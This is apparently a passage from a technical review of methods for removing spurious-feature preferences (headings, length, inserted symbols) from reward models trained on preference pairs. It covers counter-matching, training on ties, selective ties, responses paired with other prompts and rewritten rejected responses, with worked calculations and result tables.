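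The raw counts from such a design are misleading. Suppose 80 percent of the responses to a prompt have headings, whether they are right or wrong. If a developer pairs each right response with a wrong one that differs on headings, the chosen response has the headings in 80 percent of pairs. A reward model trained on these pairs would add log 4, or about 1.4 points, for headings, even though they are unrelated to correctness. Cologne and Langholz avoid this with an offset, the log of the number of eligible people in each subject's exposure group. The earlier selection formula implies nearly the same offset for preference pairs, the log of the number of wrong responses to the prompt that share the response's status on the feature. Here the offsets for responses with and without headings differ by log 4, so the learned weight for headings is zero.

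With that correction, counter-matching estimates the pool's odds ratio more precisely than random pairing does, but it doesn't remove any confounding in the pool. If a tenth of responses have an irrelevant feature, only 180 of 1,000 random pairs differ on it, while all 1,000 counter-matched pairs do. The counter-matched estimate is then as precise as one from 2,000 random pairs.

The developer can remove a preference for a feature by adding only pairs in which the wrong response has the feature and the right one lacks it. If only the chosen response has the feature in 60 pairs and only the rejected one has it in 40, adding 20 such pairs brings the feature's weight to zero. Adding 100 would bring it to −0.85, so the developer has to match the number added to the imbalance. As with balancing weights, this also penalises features that good answers need.

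The pool contains these pairs only if some right responses lack the feature and some wrong ones have it. If a is the first share and b the second, the expected number per prompt is

k(k − 1) p(1 − p) ab.

If each prompt has eight responses and a pass rate of 50 percent, and a feature appears in 90 percent of right responses and 10 percent of wrong ones, the expected number of pairs per prompt in which only the wrong response has the feature is 0.14. Ten thousand such prompts would supply about 1,400 of these pairs, compared with 113,000 in which only the right response has the feature.

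If a checker accepts only fractions, a is zero because no decimal answer gets the label "right". More sampling won't help, so the developer has to repair the checker. Where the policy rarely varies a feature by itself, a random instruction can create the variation. The developer could, for example, ask for headings in a random half of the samples and delete the request before training. Headings would then no longer depend on how well the policy understood the problem, though the request itself might affect accuracy.

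### Training on ties

Tie training, which Moya and colleagues proposed in May 2026, uses pairs with no better response. The developer finds two responses of equal quality that differ in spurious features, marks one as chosen by coin toss, and mixes the result with ordinary pairs. The training loss stays the same. If m is the difference between the two scores, the average loss over both possible labels is

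−½ [ log σ(m) + log σ(−m) ].

This is lowest, at 0.69, when m is zero. It rises to 0.81 when m is 1 and to 1.13 when m is 2, whichever response scores higher.

Suppose a reward model adds one point for headings, and only one response in a tie has them. If the coin flip labels that response as preferred, training raises the weight on headings in proportion to 1 − σ(1), or 0.27. If it labels the other response as preferred, training lowers the weight in proportion to σ(1), or 0.73. On average, training therefore lowers the weight until it reaches zero. Features that determine quality are equal in the two responses, so they cancel from the reward difference m and the tie doesn't change their weights. Matching on headings would instead leave the weight on headings undetermined.

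The ordinary pairs still pull the weight towards their own imbalance. For small score differences and spurious features that vary equally and independently, Moya and colleagues show that ties multiply the spurious weights by at most

αλ / [ αλ + (1 − α)s ],

where α is the share of ordinary pairs in the training data, and λ and s are the feature's average squared differences in the ordinary pairs and the ties. In the earlier example of 1,000 pairs, a list favoured the chosen response 60 times and the rejected one 40 times, for a weight of 0.41. Adding 100 ties that all differ on lists halves the weight to 0.20, and adding 400 reduces it to 0.08. The counting rule gives the same answers, log(110/90) and log(260/240).

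Simulated linear models followed this formula closely. The small neural networks that had stuck near 25 percent accuracy under reversed correlations reached about 70 percent when ties made up a quarter of the data. The improvement appeared only with enough training pairs, because with few pairs most errors came from noisy estimates.

Moya and colleagues also returned to their task of choosing between invented hotels. They added pairs of hotels with nearly equal value until these ties made up 30 percent of the data. In one version, the two hotels in a tie also had similar spurious attributes, such as building age and lobby size. In the second version, one hotel had the most attractive spurious attributes and the other had the least attractive.

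| Relation between spurious attributes and quality | No ties | Ties with similar attributes | Ties with contrasting attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 92% | 91% | 92% |
| Removed | 74% | 82% | 83% |
| Reversed | 64% | 77% | 87% |

Both versions used the same number of ties, so the ten-point difference in the last row can't come from extra data. In a separate test that varied the proportion of ties, a dataset with 10 percent ties raised accuracy under reversed correlations by 11.4 points, about half the gain from a dataset with 50 percent ties.

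### Choosing the most useful ties

A model learns nothing from a tie if it already scores the two responses equally. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (October 2026) used this in *Selective Tie Learning* to train on fewer ties. They first train a model without ties, use it to score both responses in every candidate tie, and keep the ties with the largest score differences in either direction. They then train a new model from the original starting point on the ordinary pairs and the selected ties. For linear scores, they prove that, to a first approximation, no other selection rule based only on score differences does better on average. The proof assumes that the candidate ties vary in the same directions as the training pairs and follow a normal distribution.

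One of their tasks used PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of paired responses with safety labels. They selected pairs with one safe and one unsafe response, marked the safe one as chosen, and inserted up to eight small blue diamonds into each response. In the training data, the safe response had more diamonds about 97 percent of the time. To make a tie, they paired a safe response with a copy of itself that had the diamonds removed. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO on 5,000 ordinary pairs and up to 2,000 ties. They also ran a similar experiment on a new version of the hotel task.

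| Test | No ties | 500 random ties | 500 selected ties | All 2,000 ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels, attributes uninformative | 73.4% | 85.7% | 92.9% | 95.8% |
| Hotels, attributes reversed | 30.5% | 74.6% | 92.1% | 95.3% |
| Safety, diamonds uninformative | 71.1% | 77.5% | 81.3% | 84.0% |

When the unsafe response usually had more diamonds, accuracy was 59.3 percent with 500 random ties, 68.4 percent with 500 selected ties and 75.5 percent with all the ties. Accuracy under reversed correlations can also rise because a model has learned the opposite shortcut, so the tests with uninformative features matter.

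On safety-task pairs where diamonds still favoured the safe response, adding all the ties lowered accuracy from 96.1 to 92.6 percent, because the model no longer relied on a cue that worked there. Hotel accuracy under the training correlations did not fall.

Continuing to train a model on ties after it has learned the cue seems less reliable than retraining it from the start. When Moya and colleagues continued training the diamond-trained model with all 2,000 ties, accuracy with uninformative diamonds rose to 81.7 percent, but the average squared score difference between texts with and without diamonds also rose, from 20.7 to 24.7. Retraining from the start reduced that difference to 0.7. Judged by accuracy alone, both models would have seemed to have largely stopped using the diamonds.

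### Are the two responses really equal?

In the hotel task, the researchers wrote the formula for quality themselves, and removing a diamond clearly leaves the advice unchanged. Nobody has such a formula for ordinary text, and human ratings and reward models are imperfect substitutes. Moya and colleagues acknowledge this objection but reply that quality doesn't have to be exactly equal, as long as the difference in quality is small compared with the difference in spurious features. Their hotel ties were only approximately equal, and a simulation with small random differences in quality reduced spurious weights by nearly as much. They leave open how much inequality the method can tolerate.

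The counting rule gives a rough estimate of how much the added ties lower the weight for soundness. Suppose sound reasoning favours the chosen response in 300 of the 1,000 ordinary pairs and the rejected one in 100, for a weight of 1.10. If 20 of the 100 added ties actually differ in soundness, the random labels split them evenly, 10 each way, and the weight falls to log(310/110), or 1.04, while the weight for lists still falls by half.

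This reply works less well when the judge who declares the ties shares the bias. If a judge unconsciously gives one point for headings, a response with headings that "ties" with one without them is one point worse in substance. Training the reward model to score the two equally preserves the judge's one-point bonus. Removing the formatting before the judge reads the responses would prevent this for headings, but not for biases that nobody has noticed.

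### Free ties from outcome labels

An outcome-labelled pool already contains many candidate ties, which are pairs of right responses or pairs of wrong responses to the same prompt. Eight responses form 28 pairs. On average, 14 of these have equal labels at a pass rate of 50 percent, and about 25 do at 5 or 95 percent. If all eight responses are right, or all eight are wrong, all 28 pairs are candidate ties. Pipelines normally discard such ties. Neither paper on tie training tests ties of this kind, so their value has to be inferred.

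Two responses with the same label can differ in true correctness. With a false positive rate of 5 percent and no false negatives, two responses labelled correct differ in true correctness 9 percent of the time if half of all responses are correct, and half the time if only 5 percent are.

Even with perfect labels, right answers can differ in reasoning, and selecting ties that differ on a suspect feature can make such differences more common. In the earlier pool of 100 responses, either sound reasoning or a shortcut was enough to reach the right answer. If a developer pairs right answers so that only one uses the shortcut, that one has unsound reasoning 60 percent of the time, while the other is always sound. Suppose the reward model adds a fixed two points for sound reasoning. Training on these ties would then push the shortcut's weight towards 1.2 points rather than zero, because a bonus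 for the shortcut makes the scores more equal.

Two wrong answers can also differ in quality, since one may contain a single slip and the other may be nonsense. Treating them as equal is a mistake if the developer wants the score to reflect partial progress. Doing so also reduces the weight the score gives to any feature that makes correctness more likely, such as careful working, whenever the two responses differ on it. Equal-label pairs are therefore safest for features such as headings, after the developer has checked the reasoning in both responses. For shortcuts, the developer needs a better measure of quality than the label.

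### Responses from other prompts

An older method, *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), needs no list of spurious features. It divides the causes of a preference into how well each response serves the prompt and artefacts that depend on the responses alone, such as length or bold text. To separate the two, it pairs responses with the wrong prompts when training the reward model.

One method combines each training example with two others drawn at random. A response written for the prompt counts as better than any response written for another prompt, which gives eight new pairs. Two responses written for other prompts count as a tie, which gives six more. A response with bold text wins under its own prompt but loses under others, so bold text becomes about equally common among the winners and losers of the new pairs.

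Liu and colleagues started with 700,000 preference pairs and a 9-billion-parameter model that takes both responses as input together. They kept only new pairs that an ordinary reward model predicted poorly, for a total of 2.4 million examples. Average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6 to 84.2 percent, and accuracy on difficult chat comparisons rose from 51.5 to 65.6 percent. Policies trained with DPO on the new model's choices wrote shorter responses, and their length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 rose from 33.5 to 52.5 percent. Leaving out the ties lowered that rate only to 51.7 percent, so most of the benefit came from the pairs that compared relevant and irrelevant responses.

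The most relevant result for outcome-based pairs is that accuracy on reasoning, which includes mathematics and code, fell from 94.6 to 90.6 percent. Liu and colleagues suggest that artefacts matter less in these subjects. Accuracy may also have fallen because their scheme treats everything visible without the prompt as an artefact, including arithmetic slips, which a reward model can detect without seeing the question. Labelling a careful solution and a muddled one as tied, because both were written for other problems, teaches the model to ignore the difference between them.

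In their later work on ties, Moya and colleagues treat this method with some caution. In May 2026, they listed responses from other prompts as an option when the spurious feature is unknown. In their October paper, they explained that their theory doesn't cover such ties, because responses to different questions generally differ in quality too. No experimental comparison has been done yet.

### Rewriting responses

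A developer can write a wrong response with the feature instead of searching the pool for one. Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs from the Skywork data in which neither response showed a given bias and had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected response to add it. Each new pair consists of the original chosen response and the rewritten rejected one. They then fine-tuned existing reward models on these pairs, along with ordinary chat comparisons to limit side effects.

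Averaged over five features, the share of test pairs that the reward models ranked differently from most people fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percent. The gap between how often models and people favoured the version with the feature fell by 10.6 percentage points, to about 10 points. Overall accuracy on RewardBench hardly changed.

Results varied widely around the average. Disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose from 12.6 to 17.3 percent for structure and from 40.6 to 44.4 percent for sycophancy. The models had already favoured structured responses about as often as people did, and agreement with the user less often, so the new pairs increased disagreement by weakening these preferences further. For sycophancy, a developer might welcome this, since people's own preference for agreement is part of the problem.

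This overcorrection follows from the design, because the added feature is always in the rejected response. On their own, the new pairs keep lowering the feature's weight for as long as training continues, whereas ties stop changing the weight once it reaches zero.

The new pairs also differ in more than the added feature. The chosen response was already better, and GPT-4o rewrote only the rejected one. If GPT-4o leaves traces in its wording, the reward model can learn to penalise them as a new spurious feature. Bharadwaj and colleagues used double rewriting to guard against this when they measured bias, but not when they built the training pairs.

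Applying double rewriting to training would combine this method with ties. A language model adds headings to a right answer, then removes them, and a coin toss decides which rewrite counts as chosen. Because the label is random, any remaining trace of rewriting can't predict it. But if rewriting damages the reasoning, the pair would train the reward model to ignore that damage. For outcome data, the developer can run the checker on both versions and discard the pair if the results differ, though this catches only damage that changes the outcome.

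### Comparing the designs

The table compares the designs. The gains come from different tasks and measures, so they can't be used to rank the methods. None comes from a reward model trained on right-wrong pairs.

| Design | Bias it addresses | What it needs | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-matching | Imprecise estimates for a rare feature | A measured feature and counts for the offset | 94% detection instead of 38% with random controls, in Cologne and Langholz's simulation |
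| Extra pairs in which the wrong response has the feature | A known preference | Such pairs in the pool, and a feature that deserves no weight | None measured |
| Constructed ties | Any feature that differs within the ties | Responses of nearly equal quality | Hotel accuracy under reversed correlations up from 64% to 87% |
| Ties selected by score difference | The same, with fewer ties | A pool of ties and a model trained without them | Safety accuracy with uninformative diamonds of 81.3%, instead of 77.5% with random ties |
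| Equal-label ties | Features unrelated to quality among responses with the same label | The full labelled pool and a check on reasoning | None measured |
| Responses from other prompts | Features that matter regardless of the prompt | Only the existing dataset | RewardBench up 3.5 points in Liu and colleagues' test, but reasoning down 4.0 |
| Rewritten rejected responses | A named feature that the model overvalues | A rewriter that changes little else | Disagreement with people down 6.9 points in Bharadwaj and colleagues' test |
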